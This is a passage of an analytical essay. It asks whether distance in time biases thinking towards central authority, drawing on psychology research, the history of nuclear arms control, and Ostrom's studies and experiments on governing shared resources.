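Distance in time therefore probably makes people think slightly more abstractly, though much less so than the early experiments suggested. All of these figures concern short periods. Soderberg and colleagues found that effects grew by about 0.001 standard deviations for each extra day between the two dates, but they limited that analysis to gaps of up to a year. At that rate, a gap of a century would produce an effect of more than 36 standard deviations, which is absurd, so the growth must slow down somewhere. We cannot infer from these studies how people think about the next thousand years.

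### Hanson's step from ideals to institutions

Hanson builds a broader theory on this research. In *Near-Far Summary*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he proposes that the features of near thinking tend to bring each other to mind, as do the features of far thinking. He thinks far thinking provides the flexibility and self-control that civilisation needs, but is also more deluded and hypocritical than near thinking.

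In *You Don't Rule The World*, Hanson observes that when people discuss whole nations or long periods, they prefer to talk about values. They may neglect physical and organisational limits because they do not understand them, but they also neglect political limits, which they usually claim to understand well. They follow closely which coalition is gaining power but show little interest in what compromise the coalitions could reach. Hanson thinks this is because people discuss big issues mainly to show loyalty to their side, and anyone who proposes a compromise may look like a traitor. One reader offered a simpler explanation, that practical limits on distant events are very hard to work out.

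In *Will Design Escape Selection?*, Hanson notices that people explain the future differently from the past. Historians explain broad trends largely by competition between firms, empires and species. But when people imagine a hopeful future, it is usually one that somebody designed. In H. G. Wells's work, natural selection produces the dystopia in *The Time Machine*, and conscious planning produces the utopia in *Things to Come*. The long-term vision Hanson now meets most often is of a single artificial intelligence that redesigns itself and then the universe, with no rivals left.

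He thinks this taste for design comes from growing wealth, which has returned people to the attitudes of foragers, who made important decisions by consensus. A reader objected that foragers left no written records and that the existing evidence suggests the opposite. The observation about Wells and his successors does not depend on this explanation.

Put together, Hanson's posts suggest the following argument:

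1. People think more abstractly about the distant future.
2. Abstract thinking gives more weight to ideals and less to whether a plan is feasible.
3. The main drawbacks of a central authority, such as its wages, its mistakes and the difficulty of removing bad rulers, are matters of feasibility.
4. A central authority therefore looks better from a distance than the same authority would look close up.

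The evidence for the second step comes from experiments on choices. In one by Alexander Todorov and colleagues, which Soderberg and colleagues describe, people said how willing they were to sign up for various promotional campaigns. When a campaign was unlikely to take place, they cared more about how attractive it was and less about how easy it would be to take part. This experiment varied likelihood instead of time, and the choices had nothing to do with government. Soderberg and colleagues found that distance had a medium-sized average effect on judgements and choices of this kind. The multilab project did not test these effects, but Calderon and colleagues ask how distance could have large effects on choices if it barely affects abstraction, which is supposed to cause those effects.

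Even if every step held, the result might be small. Suppose each of the two steps after the first passes on half of the effect. The multilab project's effect of 0.08 standard deviations would then become an effect of 0.02 standard deviations on support for a central authority. On a scale from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 25 points, that is half a point. The larger effect that Sánchez and colleagues found would give 1.7 points, and the original 0.92 would give nearly 6.

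Another problem with the last step is that a decentralised agreement has practical drawbacks too. An inspector at the lake leaves each village at minus 0.5, but someone who forgets the inspector's wages will think the result is 0. If three villages refuse to sign the agreement, the ten villages average minus 2.1, but someone who forgets that villages can refuse will also think the result is 0. Forgetting these details makes the inspector look better by 0.5 and the agreement look better by 2.1, so in this case thinking about the distant future should make people more favourable to the agreement. If the inspector were likely to become a tyrant, the comparison could go the other way. Neglecting feasibility makes every ideal look better, and it favours central control only if the drawbacks of central control are larger or easier to forget.

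Research on political attitudes supports this more general reading. In 2010, Ledgerwood, Trope and Shelly Chaiken told people the opinion of a stranger they expected to meet, then asked how they would vote on a policy that would start either next week or next year. The stranger's opinion influenced answers about next week, while answers about next year followed the political values participants had reported earlier. If that result is reliable, thinking about the distant future would make people who trust governments more favourable to a central authority and people who distrust them more opposed to it, and average support might not change. But the study belongs to the same literature that has replicated badly.

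Hanson himself has collected findings that fit his theory poorly. In *Far Idealism Puzzles*, he points out that people help more when they picture one particular person in need than a large group, although the group is more abstract, and that they care less about distant or unlikely events. He concludes that other things besides distance affect how idealistic people are. Indifference could matter a good deal here, because someone who doesn't much care about the year 2500 may not want to pay for an inspector of any kind.

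### A plan is easier to picture than an adjustment

Goldstein and Salib offer an explanation that does not depend on abstraction. They compare writers on the distant future to Karl Marx, who also lived at the start of a great economic change. Marx identified real forces, such as downward pressure on wages and the concentration of wealth and power. He projected them forward, predicted a crisis and called for a new kind of society. But wages rose, and Goldstein and Salib add that inequality is now lower than in his day and political power is more widely spread. Marx had not foreseen the responses to these forces, including the welfare state and new kinds of work that nobody in a nineteenth-century society of coal miners could have imagined, such as the work of ultrasound technicians.

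Someone can set out a plan for a new society in a few pages, but no one can list in advance the thousands of adjustments that might make it unnecessary, because people haven't invented them yet. The further ahead people look, the more of these adjustments are still to be invented, so going without a plan looks more and more like doing nothing.

Goldstein and Salib see the same pattern in worries about who will own space. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse fear that whoever first claims the resources of space could keep them forever, and mention remedies ranging from common ownership to a ban on development. Goldstein and Salib reply that early fortunes rarely last. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie gained enormous leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its world market today. Owners trade what they have, high prices encourage people to invent substitutes,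 and governments can break up monopolies.

The comparison with Marx is a useful warning, but it is one case, chosen after its outcome was known. The foragers whom farmers displaced also faced a change they had not chosen, and no new institution rescued most of them. Central authorities also made some of the responses that proved Marx wrong. Breaking up Standard Oil took a national government with final authority, and no comparable body exists over national governments. A society can recover from decades of low wages and then improve its laws, but this adjustment takes time and is impossible if the society goes extinct.

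### The view from above

James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes what happens when officials simplify a complicated place so that they can manage it. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, German foresters replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species, usually Norway spruce. Officials could now count the trees and predict timber income. The first crop grew well, but later ones did worse, because the foresters had removed much of the undergrowth and wildlife that kept the soil healthy. Peasants also lost a source of grazing, firewood and medicinal plants, none of which appeared in the official tables.

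Somebody who writes about the year 3000 has even less detail than those officials had, and works mostly with totals, such as the population, the energy supply and the probability of extinction. The lake becomes a single number for how dirty the water is. That number is enough to instruct an inspector, who can be told to keep it below 5, but it can't describe the bargain with the tannery, which depends on facts about particular villages. Friedrich Hayek thought planners would always lack this sort of local knowledge.

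Unlike the neglect of feasibility, this explanation accounts for a bias towards central control in particular. But Scott thought that simplification led to disaster only when combined with great confidence in scientific planning, a state willing to use force and a society too weak to resist. A writer with a simplified picture of the future has no power to impose it. Some problems are also simple at the largest scale. For carbon dioxide, the world total is the right measure, even if the best way to reduce it differs from place to place.

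### Who "we" are, and who would be in charge

Writers on the distant future often use "we" for humanity, as in "we should not settle other stars until we have decided what is worth wanting". No person or organisation can at present do this, and individual readers can't act on it separately. It could be done only if everyone agreed, or if some authority could decide for everyone and stop those who disagreed. The writer may be assuming such an authority without having argued for it or noticed the assumption.

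Replacing "we" with the names of the parties usually exposes the assumption that they will act together. "Some 190 governments and every company with a rocket should hold back" raises the question of what happens when one of them refuses. The assumption is easier to make about the distant future, because nobody can name the governments and companies of the year 3000. But supporters of decentralised coordination also say "we", as in "we should sign a treaty". Like the neglect of feasibility, saying "we" may hide how hard coordination is without making people prefer either approach.

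Hanson writes in *You Don't Rule The World* that people discussing large-scale policy usually say what they would do if they, their nation or their favoured coalition were in charge. Suppose a person thinks a world authority would be worth 10 if her own side ran it and minus 20 if her opponents did. If her side has a one in five chance of running it, the authority is worth minus 14 to her on average. If she imagines only her own side running it, she will value it at 10. She should support it only if her side's chance is above two in three.

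At the lake, everybody knows the candidates for inspector next spring, and one of them may be the tannery owner's cousin. Nobody knows who the inspector will be in 200 years, so people may imagine somebody they would trust. But ignorance can also make people careful. The philosopher John Rawls expected that people choosing rules for a society without knowing their own place in it would protect themselves against having the worst one. Similarly, a villager who doesn't know who the future inspector will be might insist on strict limits on the inspector's powers. Experiments would be needed to show which reaction is more common.

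In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticise the study of existential risks, which are dangers that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. They argue that the field's most influential approach rests on moral views that few people share and mixes the question of what might kill everyone with the question of what future would be best. They also criticise its vague definitions, its arbitrary classifications of risks and its neglect of methods that other risk researchers use. They think it pays too little attention to the dangers of exceptional measures, such as extensive surveillance, taken to prevent a catastrophe.

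If they are right, any preference for central control in this literature may come from a small group's shared assumptions and have little to do with how distant the future is. The same people might favour central solutions to next year's problems as well. Cremer and Kemp recommend that the field draw on a wider range of people and make its policy advice more democratic. That could correct for an unusual set of authors, but it would do less to correct a bias that distance produces in everybody, since a larger and more varied group would have it too.

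### An experiment that would settle it

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people's support for central institutions changes when the same problem is set further in the future, though such a test would not be hard to design. The existing studies either concern door locks, flats and promotional campaigns, or cover particular policies without comparing ways of organising them.

Researchers could describe a danger that has a 10 per cent chance of killing 100 million people during one particular year, so that the danger does not build up over time. Some participants would read that the year is 5 years away, others 50 and others 500. All of them would then see two possible responses, a world authority with its own inspectors and the power to punish any state, and a treaty under which states inspect one another and close their markets to cheats. The description would state that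 both cost the same and reduce the danger by the same amount.

Participants would divide 100 points between the two responses. Asking them to rate their support for each one separately would work less well, because people who care less about distant events might rate both low.

To find out why distance matters, if it does, half of the participants would also read a page on how each response would work in practice. It would cover who appoints the inspectors, how to dismiss a bad one, what mistakes to expect and what happens when a state refuses to take part. The possible results would mean different things:

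| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Distance raises support for the authority, but only among people who did not read the page | They overlook the costs of running a centre |
| Distance raises support for the authority in both halves | Something else is at work, such as imagining one's own side in charge |
| Distance makes people's answers follow their existing politics more closely | Distance strengthens ideals of every kind |
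| Distance makes no difference | Any preference among writers comes from the problems they study or from who they are |

In another version, the head of the authority could come from a rival country. If that removed the effect of distance, Hanson's suggestion that people imagine their own side in charge would look much stronger.

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 1,570 people in each. To test three dates, each with and without the extra page, they would need six groups, or about 9,400 people, which is fewer than the multilab project recruited. They would need more people to test whether the page changes the effect of distance.

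Keeping the problem the same is hard, because participants may assume that in 500 years the world will already have a single government, or that machines will do all the inspecting. The description would have to rule out these assumptions, and the researchers would have to ask participants afterwards whether they had believed it. Students who take part for course credit may also think differently from researchers who study existential risk, so somebody should repeat the experiment with those researchers.

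### Good reasons for a distant view

A difference between the two groups would show that at least one of them had misjudged, but not which one. The group thinking about the distant future could be the more accurate one, because people who look at the near future also make mistakes. For example, a village that has to pay 0.5 towards an inspector this spring may give too much weight to that payment and too little to the loss of 7 in every later year.

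Thinking about a longer period might also lead someone to favour central control for sound reasons. One is that small yearly risks compound. Another, given by a reader of *Will Design Escape Selection?*, is that nuclear weapons have made competition between states too destructive to continue. On that view, people became more interested in design because the world had changed. People with similar fears about nuclear weapons and shared resources have made forecasts that we can check against later events.

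The long growth of political units also suggests a more centralised future. Alexander Wendt's *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003) cites the anthropologist Robert Carneiro's estimate that there were about 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today. Wendt thinks the process will end in a world state, with a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He argues that people and groups struggle for recognition as equals, and that better weapons make it increasingly dangerous to deny them that recognition. In his view, a world empire would be unstable because its subjects would keep struggling. The struggle would end only when a common power guaranteed recognition to everyone. A world state might still leave national armies in place if it could command a collective response to threats.

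Carneiro's figures imply that the number of political units halved about every 260 years. At that rate, going from 200 to one would take roughly another 2,000 years. The trend also depends heavily on the period chosen. The United Nations had 51 members when it began in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. A trend is also weak support for a recommendation. Someone convinced that a world state is coming may have good reason to think about how to make it tolerable, and still wish it were not coming.

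Many visions of the distant future involve no central control. In *The High Frontier* (1976), Gerard O'Neill imagined people living in large artificial habitats in space, where small communities could govern themselves and try different ways of life. In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996), John Perry Barlow told governments that they had no authority online. Blockchain enthusiasts have hoped that software could replace banks, courts and company boards. Hanson's own vision of the far future is full of competition, and Goldstein and Salib's contains countless planets in a loose federation.

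These visions can neglect practical details as thoroughly as any plan for a world government. In 2016, thousands of people put money into The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain that was supposed to run by computer code without managers. An attacker used a flaw in the code to take about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, worth roughly $50 million at the time. Most of the network then adopted altered software that returned the money, while a minority refused and continued with the old version. The founders had not planned for such a political decision. Examples like this fit better with the idea that thinking about the distant future makes people neglect feasibility than with the idea that it makes them favour central control.

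Finding a bias towards central control would make people's support for it weaker evidence that it is best, but would not show that they are wrong. Suppose that careful people endorse a central authority 80 per cent of the time when it is the best choice and 20 per cent of the time when it is not. If somebody initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the authority is best, one endorsement should raise that to 80 per cent. Now suppose that thinking about the distant future raises the rates of endorsement to 90 and 60 per cent. The same endorsement should then raise the probability only to 60 per cent. If all the endorsers share the bias, additional endorsements also provide less evidence than they seem to. The bias would not weaken the endorsers' arguments, because anyone can work out how small risks accumulate without knowing why Bostrom or anybody else became interested in them.

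## How shared dangers have been managed without a single centre

Twice in the twentieth century, well-informed people predicted that only a strong central authority could prevent a disaster. After 1945, some of the most famous scientists and philosophers alive said this about nuclear war. From the late 1960s, ecologists and political theorists said it about overgrazed pastures, emptied fisheries and other damage to shared resources. No world government was formed, and many communities kept running their own pastures and canals, so we can compare both predictions with what happened.

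### Einstein and Russell on the bomb

In *Control of Atomic Bomb*, an article from October 1945, Einstein argued that wars were inevitable as long as powerful states remained sovereign, and that the bomb had only made war more destructive. He thought an atomic war might kill two-thirds of humanity, though enough people and books would survive to rebuild civilisation. He wanted the United States, the Soviet Union and Great Britain to found a world government and give it all their armed forces and the secret of the bomb. Smaller countries could join or stay out.

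Einstein feared that a world government might become a tyranny, but he feared another war more. If states did not create a world government by agreement, he expected a conqueror to impose a worse one. In a 1947 passage reprinted in The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008), he added that no member should be free to leave, and admitted that this created a risk of civil war.

Scientists who had built the bomb took the same message to the public. *One world or none* (Masters and Way, 1946) collected essays by Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer and others for the new Federation of American Scientists. The paperback cost a dollar and sold about 100,000 copies. Einstein wrote in his essay that he was "convinced there is only one way out": a supranational organisation that would make it impossible for any country to wage war (quoted in PeaceVoice's *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear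 Destruction*).

In *The Bomb and Civilization*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1945) called for an international authority with its own army, control of all uranium, and the sole power to make atomic bombs. He feared this was "Utopian", because the Americans and the Russians would each insist on keeping the means to exterminate the other. In a lecture reported by The Spectator (1947), he accepted that inspectors might stop countries making bombs in peacetime, but thought only a world government could stop them once a war had begun.

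Russell was also willing to threaten war. According to *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994), he argued publicly from 1945 to 1947 that the West should go to war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control, and that the Soviet government would probably give way. In a private letter of May 1948 he still supported the threat but no longer expected it to work. The following year the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, and a quick Western victory was no longer plausible. Even a terrible war to create a world government can seem justified to people who believe that nothing else can prevent the end of civilisation. If they are wrong, acting on that belief could cause millions of needless deaths.

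### The Baruch Plan

The American government considered something narrower than a world state when it asked five consultants, including Oppenheimer, how countries could control atomic energy together. Their *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) is often called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They began by looking for a good system of inspection, but concluded unanimously that a ban on atomic weapons offered "no prospect of security" if it relied on inspection and similar policing.

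Their reasons were practical. Much of the work needed to build a power station is also needed to build a bomb, so a country could prepare to make a bomb while appearing to work on a power station. A single plant for separating uranium would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments. The job would be too dreary to attract talented scientists, and less talented ones could not search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Countries that suspected each other of cheating would also have a reason to cheat first.

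The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own and run the dangerous activities, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. The plan centralised only these activities and left countries, companies and universities as free as possible to do the rest. Because only the authority could lawfully run such a plant, finding anyone else running one would be enough to raise the alarm. The authority would spread its plants around the world, so that if a country seized those on its territory, others would be warned and able to respond.

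The plan depended on atomic energy requiring uranium. Barnard and colleagues observed that protection would be far harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Their plan would not have worked in the world Bostrom imagines, where a bomb can be made from glass, metal and a battery.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) added swift punishment for violators, which no great power could veto. He reasoned that a country might have a bomb within twelve months of seizing one of the authority's plants, which left no time for long debates. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the system of control was working. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

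Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, as the American diplomat Smith (1946) summarised the proposal in a telegram. The UN's atomic commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto Baruch's plan in the Security Council, and the plan went no further.

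According to a history published by the US Energy Department's OSTI, the United States refused to disarm first because Soviet troops in Europe worried Washington as its own conventional forces shrank. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) argues that Stalin would not accept limits on Soviet sovereignty or risk locking in an American lead. He had some reason to worry, because a chapter of the consultants' report, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, told Americans that they would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down halfway, since the existing plants were on their soil.

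Better drafting might not have saved the Baruch Plan. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin started a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either.

Suppose, for illustration, that the handover takes five years and each side thinks there is a 10 per cent chance every year that the other will back out. A side that disarms at the start faces about a 41 per cent chance of ending up defenceless, so each insists on going second. A central authority might have removed this fear, but the fear prevented anyone from creating one. We can therefore learn a good deal from the plan's failure about how hard such an authority is to build, but very little about how well it would have worked.

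### Deterrence and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union relied on deterrence to prevent nuclear war. By the 1960s, an attack by either would have been suicidal because the other could destroy it even after a surprise attack, partly because both kept missiles on submarines that were hard to find. Deterrence on its own is closer to uncoordinated competition than to an agreement, but the two governments gradually added agreements to it, including a direct communications link in 1963 and limits on missiles from 1972.

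The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, let the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire any, and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they were not diverting nuclear material. They kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology.

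Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than people once feared. In March 1963, President Kennedy worried that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He then raised the possible number to 25 (Gard, 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). There are nine today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads left on their territory.

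Kennedy's forecast for 1970 described what would happen if agreements failed. Time's *Week of Mar. 29, 1963* includes the words "unless we are successful" in the forecast, and he was then seeking a ban on nuclear tests. The low number of nuclear-armed countries is consistent with treaties having helped, although some countries might have decided against such expensive weapons anyway.

To limit the spread of nuclear weapons, each superpower acted partly as a central authority within its own alliance, rather than relying on free agreement among equals. Neither superpower had authority over the other, but the United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea to stop working towards a bomb, and its promises to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan gave them less reason to want one.

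Inspection has had a mixed record. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and they uncovered it only after the Gulf War of 1991. The agency then obtained wider powers in countries that agreed to them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The consultants of 1946 were right that inspection could not guarantee compliance, but they underestimated how much an imperfect system could achieve when most countries preferred not to have the bomb as long as their neighbours didn't have it either.

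The danger remains very large. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. SIPRI believes that between 2,100 and 2,200 were mounted on ballistic missiles and kept on high alert.

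### Near misses and the problem of survival

Deterrence has nearly failed by accident several times. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the American navy dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack from a training programme appeared on the real warning screens of the American air defence command. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a report by Patricia Lewis and colleagues for the British institute Chatham House, describes thirteen cases of near use between 1962 and 2002.

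Some people think these incidents show that the system had enough layers of human judgement to catch its errors, while others think they show that it depended on who happened to be on duty. Counting near misses cannot settle this without some idea of how likely each was to end in war, and nobody can know what a different officer would have done that night in 1983.

The eighty years without a nuclear war since Nagasaki are only weak evidence that the yearly risk is low. If the chance of such a war were 1 per cent a year, there would be a 45 per cent chance of getting through eighty years without one. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance would be 92 per cent. Somebody who began by thinking these two rates equally likely should now think the lower one about twice as likely as the higher. The difference between the rates matters more over longer periods, because yearly risks compound. The chance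 of getting through a thousand years without a nuclear war would be about 37 per cent at the lower rate and less than 0.01 per cent at the higher.

The evidence may be weaker still, because if a danger kills everybody whenever it strikes, all historians will find that it has never struck, however high the risk was. Some philosophers think people should still count their own survival as evidence that the risk was low, since they were more likely to survive if it was. Others think survival is almost no evidence about the risk, because nobody could have observed anything else.

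The problem is less serious for a war that leaves survivors. If Einstein was right that a third of humanity would live through an atomic war, survivors would have recorded one, so the absence of such a war from the record is some evidence. The problem applies in full to extinction, the danger for which many people most want a central authority.

*Revisiting One World or None* (2007), an essay from the Federation of American Scientists, looks back at the 1946 book *One World or None* and concludes that nuclear dangers do not require a world government. It says the book's writers underrated deterrence and failed to foresee the division of the world into two camps. They imagined many wary nuclear powers with shifting alliances, which the essay considers closer to the present world than the Cold War was. Nine nuclear powers have 36 relationships to keep stable, compared with one for two powers,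 though many of those 36 pairs have little to fight about. Success in managing nuclear dangers during the Cold War is therefore an uncertain guide to the future.

### Hardin, Ophuls and the case for coercion

Fisheries and pastures provide better evidence, because when one collapses, people survive to describe what went wrong and can compare it with others elsewhere. The prediction that such resources would collapse without strong government owes most to the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who wrote in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." He asked readers to imagine a pasture open to everyone. A herder who adds a cow gets all the profit but bears only a small part of the damage from overgrazing, so every herder keeps adding cows until the grass is gone.

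Hardin was mainly interested in population growth and wanted to limit people's freedom to have children. For shared resources in general, he recommended private ownership or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes that a majority accepts. Such coercion need not involve a dictator, but in 1978 he wrote that people in a crowded world must answer to a coercive force outside themselves, which he called a Leviathan, after Hobbes's sovereign.

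The political scientist William Ophuls had already gone further in *Leviathan or Oblivion?* (1973), arguing that cooperation could not solve environmental problems and that the case for a government with major coercive powers was overwhelming. The economist Robert Heilbroner had also suggested in 1974 that "iron governments", perhaps military ones, might be necessary.

Hardin's reasoning holds for a pasture open to everybody, as it did for the ten villages when nothing aligned their actions. But most real commons belonged to particular groups, which had rules about who could use them and how much they could take. Hardin conceded in the 1990s that he should have written about an "unmanaged" commons.

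### Cows and fines in Törbel

Elinor Ostrom looked for groups that had kept a shared resource productive for a long time. One of her main examples in *Governing the Commons* (1990) is Törbel, a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people that the anthropologist Robert Netting had studied. Its families own their fields and hay meadows privately but share the high summer pasture, the forest and the irrigation system. In 1483 the villagers signed articles setting up an association to regulate the shared land. An outsider who bought land in the village gained no right to use the shared land.

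Under a rule from 1517, no citizen may send more cows to the summer pasture than he can feed during the winter. Winter hay comes from a family's own meadows, so no family can take more of the shared pasture by adding cows just for the summer. Cheating is also hard to hide, because neighbours know roughly how much hay each family has, and the villagers count the cows going up the mountain to work out each family's share of the cheese.

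A local official fines anyone who exceeds the limit, and keeps half the fine. That gives him a reason to look for offenders, though it might also tempt him to accuse innocent people. The citizens vote on the village's rules. The association that runs the summer pasture meets yearly and elects its officials, so people can replace one who abuses his position. The owners of the cattle also elect the people who hire the herders and maintain the paths and huts.

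Some communities that share a resource don't need to pay anyone to monitor its use. Farmers on some Spanish canals take water in turn, and the next in line waits at the canal. He can see if the farmer before him runs over time, and has good reason to complain. Ostrom noticed that people often monitor each other as a by-product of using a resource, so monitoring takes little extra effort.

By comparing such cases with others that had broken down, she arrived at eight "design principles" that long-lasting arrangements tend to share:

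1. It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people's benefits are in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence and its repetition.
6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
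7. Higher authorities accept the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Large systems have several layers, with small groups inside bigger ones.

Ostrom thought small first penalties suited people who would go on living together. A farmer who breaks a rule in a bad year may be desperate, and a heavy fine could turn him against his neighbours. A light fine reminds him that others are watching and reassures them that he has not got away with it.

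Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 studies that had tested the principles directly or indirectly, and found them well supported. They split three of the principles in two, making eleven, for instance by separating the boundary around the users from the boundary around the resource. Jacopo Baggio and colleagues (2016) then compared 69 fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, and found that knowing who belongs to the group matters most when the resource moves, as fish do, while monitoring matters more when it stays in place.

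These comparisons cannot prove that the principles cause success. A village where people already trust each other may find it easier both to elect monitors and to protect its forest. Tara Slough and colleagues (2021) therefore ran randomised trials in six countries. They introduced community monitoring of forests or water in 400 communities and compared them with 347 others. Most of the 400 took it up, and monitoring modestly reduced use of the resource. Monitoring seems to help even when outsiders suggest it, but adding one principle does not make a community manage its resources as well as Törbel does.

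### Where commons failed, and what states supplied

Ostrom also described failures, including two fisheries where nobody managed to restrain the growing number of users. In the Turkish port of Bodrum, large trawlers and charter boats joined the small local boats, and the fishers never agreed on limits. In the Sri Lankan village of Mawelle, fishers took turns using the beach for their large nets, but they could not stop newcomers from adding more nets, and national officials did not enforce a legal limit.

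Central control has failed too. Canada's federal government took charge of the cod off Newfoundland when it extended its fishing limits to 200 miles in 1977. Its scientists overestimated the stock, and it set the quotas too high. By 1992 so few cod were left that the government had to close the fishery, which put tens of thousands of people out of work. A single regulator solved the problem of competing countries, but also meant that one wrong estimate affected the whole stock.

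The successes Ostrom studied often depended on a state in the background. Cities and water companies near Los Angeles pumped so much groundwater that seawater began to seep into some of their wells. No pumper wanted to cut back alone. They eventually negotiated reductions among themselves, but did so during lawsuits. The state supplied engineers who measured how much water there was, judges who made the agreements binding, and laws that let the users form districts with the power to tax pumping. The users wrote most of the rules, and the courts dealt with those who would not sign.

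The campaign to protect the ozone layer managed without a central authority over states. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, members phased out CFCs and similar chemicals and restricted trade in them with countries that stayed outside, which made staying out less attractive. Richer members paid much of the cost for poorer ones. It also helped that few companies made the chemicals and that those companies could develop substitutes.

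Members of the Montreal Protocol can detect violations by testing the air. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, which the protocol had banned, had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and within a few years emissions had fallen again. The treaty could withstand that kind of violation because several years of extra emissions delay the ozone layer's recovery but don't destroy the layer.

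### Experiments with talking, fines and votes

Case studies cannot separate the effects of talking, punishing and voting, but experiments can. Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, put people in groups of eight and gave each of them tokens to invest in every round. A token paid 5 cents in a private account. The alternative was a shared fund, which paid well until too many people used it. If the group put X tokens in the fund, it earned, in cents:

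23X − 0.25X²

Each member received a share of the fund's return in proportion to the tokens they had invested. The group gains the most when it invests 36 tokens in the fund, which earns 324 cents more than the private account would. But each member can profit by investing more, at the others' expense. If all eight are selfish and expect the rest to be selfish too, they invest 8 tokens each, or 64 in total, and the gain falls to 128 cents, about 40 per cent of the maximum.

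The table gives the results for groups whose members had 25 tokens per round:

| What the group could do | Share of the possible gain | After paying for fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | – |
| Talk once | 55% | – |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | – |
| Fine each other, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, then choose to have fines | 93% | 90% |

Groups that could not talk did even worse than predicted for selfish members. Talking more than doubled the gain, although Ophuls would not have expected it to help much, since the members' promises were not binding. Fines without talk were nearly useless, because members spent so much on punishing each other, sometimes in revenge. Fines worked best in groups that agreed on a plan and then chose their own system of fines, which they rarely had to use. However, the groups that chose to have fines may have been more cooperative to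 begin with.

Later experiments support the main pattern. Marco Janssen and colleagues (2010) had groups harvest a virtual resource that grew back over time, and found that punishment increased the harvest only when members could also talk. Juan Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis (2000) worked with villagers in rural Colombia who depended on local forests. A weakly enforced outside rule made them more selfish, and groups that could talk but had no such rule did better. This suggests that outside enforcement can backfire when it is too weak to deter people but official enough to make them feel that restraint is no longer their responsibility.

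In all of these experiments, the people who showed restraint also benefited from it. Oliver Hauser and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the Future*, tested whether people would show restraint when only later groups would benefit. Five people shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If they took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled for another group of five; if they took more, later groups got nothing.

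When people chose individually, most took a fair share of 10 or less, but the group almost always exhausted the pool because one person taking too much was enough to do so. If four people take 10 each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60 and the next group gets nothing.

In another version, each person proposed an amount and everyone received the median proposal. With proposals of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 20, the median is 10 and the pool survives. Groups that voted this way consistently preserved the pool. Voting let the majority restrain the greedy, and it reassured people who were willing to hold back only if others did. In a third version, the vote bound only three of the five people, and the other two could take what they liked. These groups mostly failed to preserve the pool, as the example of the three villages that never signed the lake agreement would suggest.

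Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2024) tested the same idea with groups that did not know exactly how much they could safely take. Voting still protected the resource, which is encouraging because the safe limit is seldom known for real dangers.

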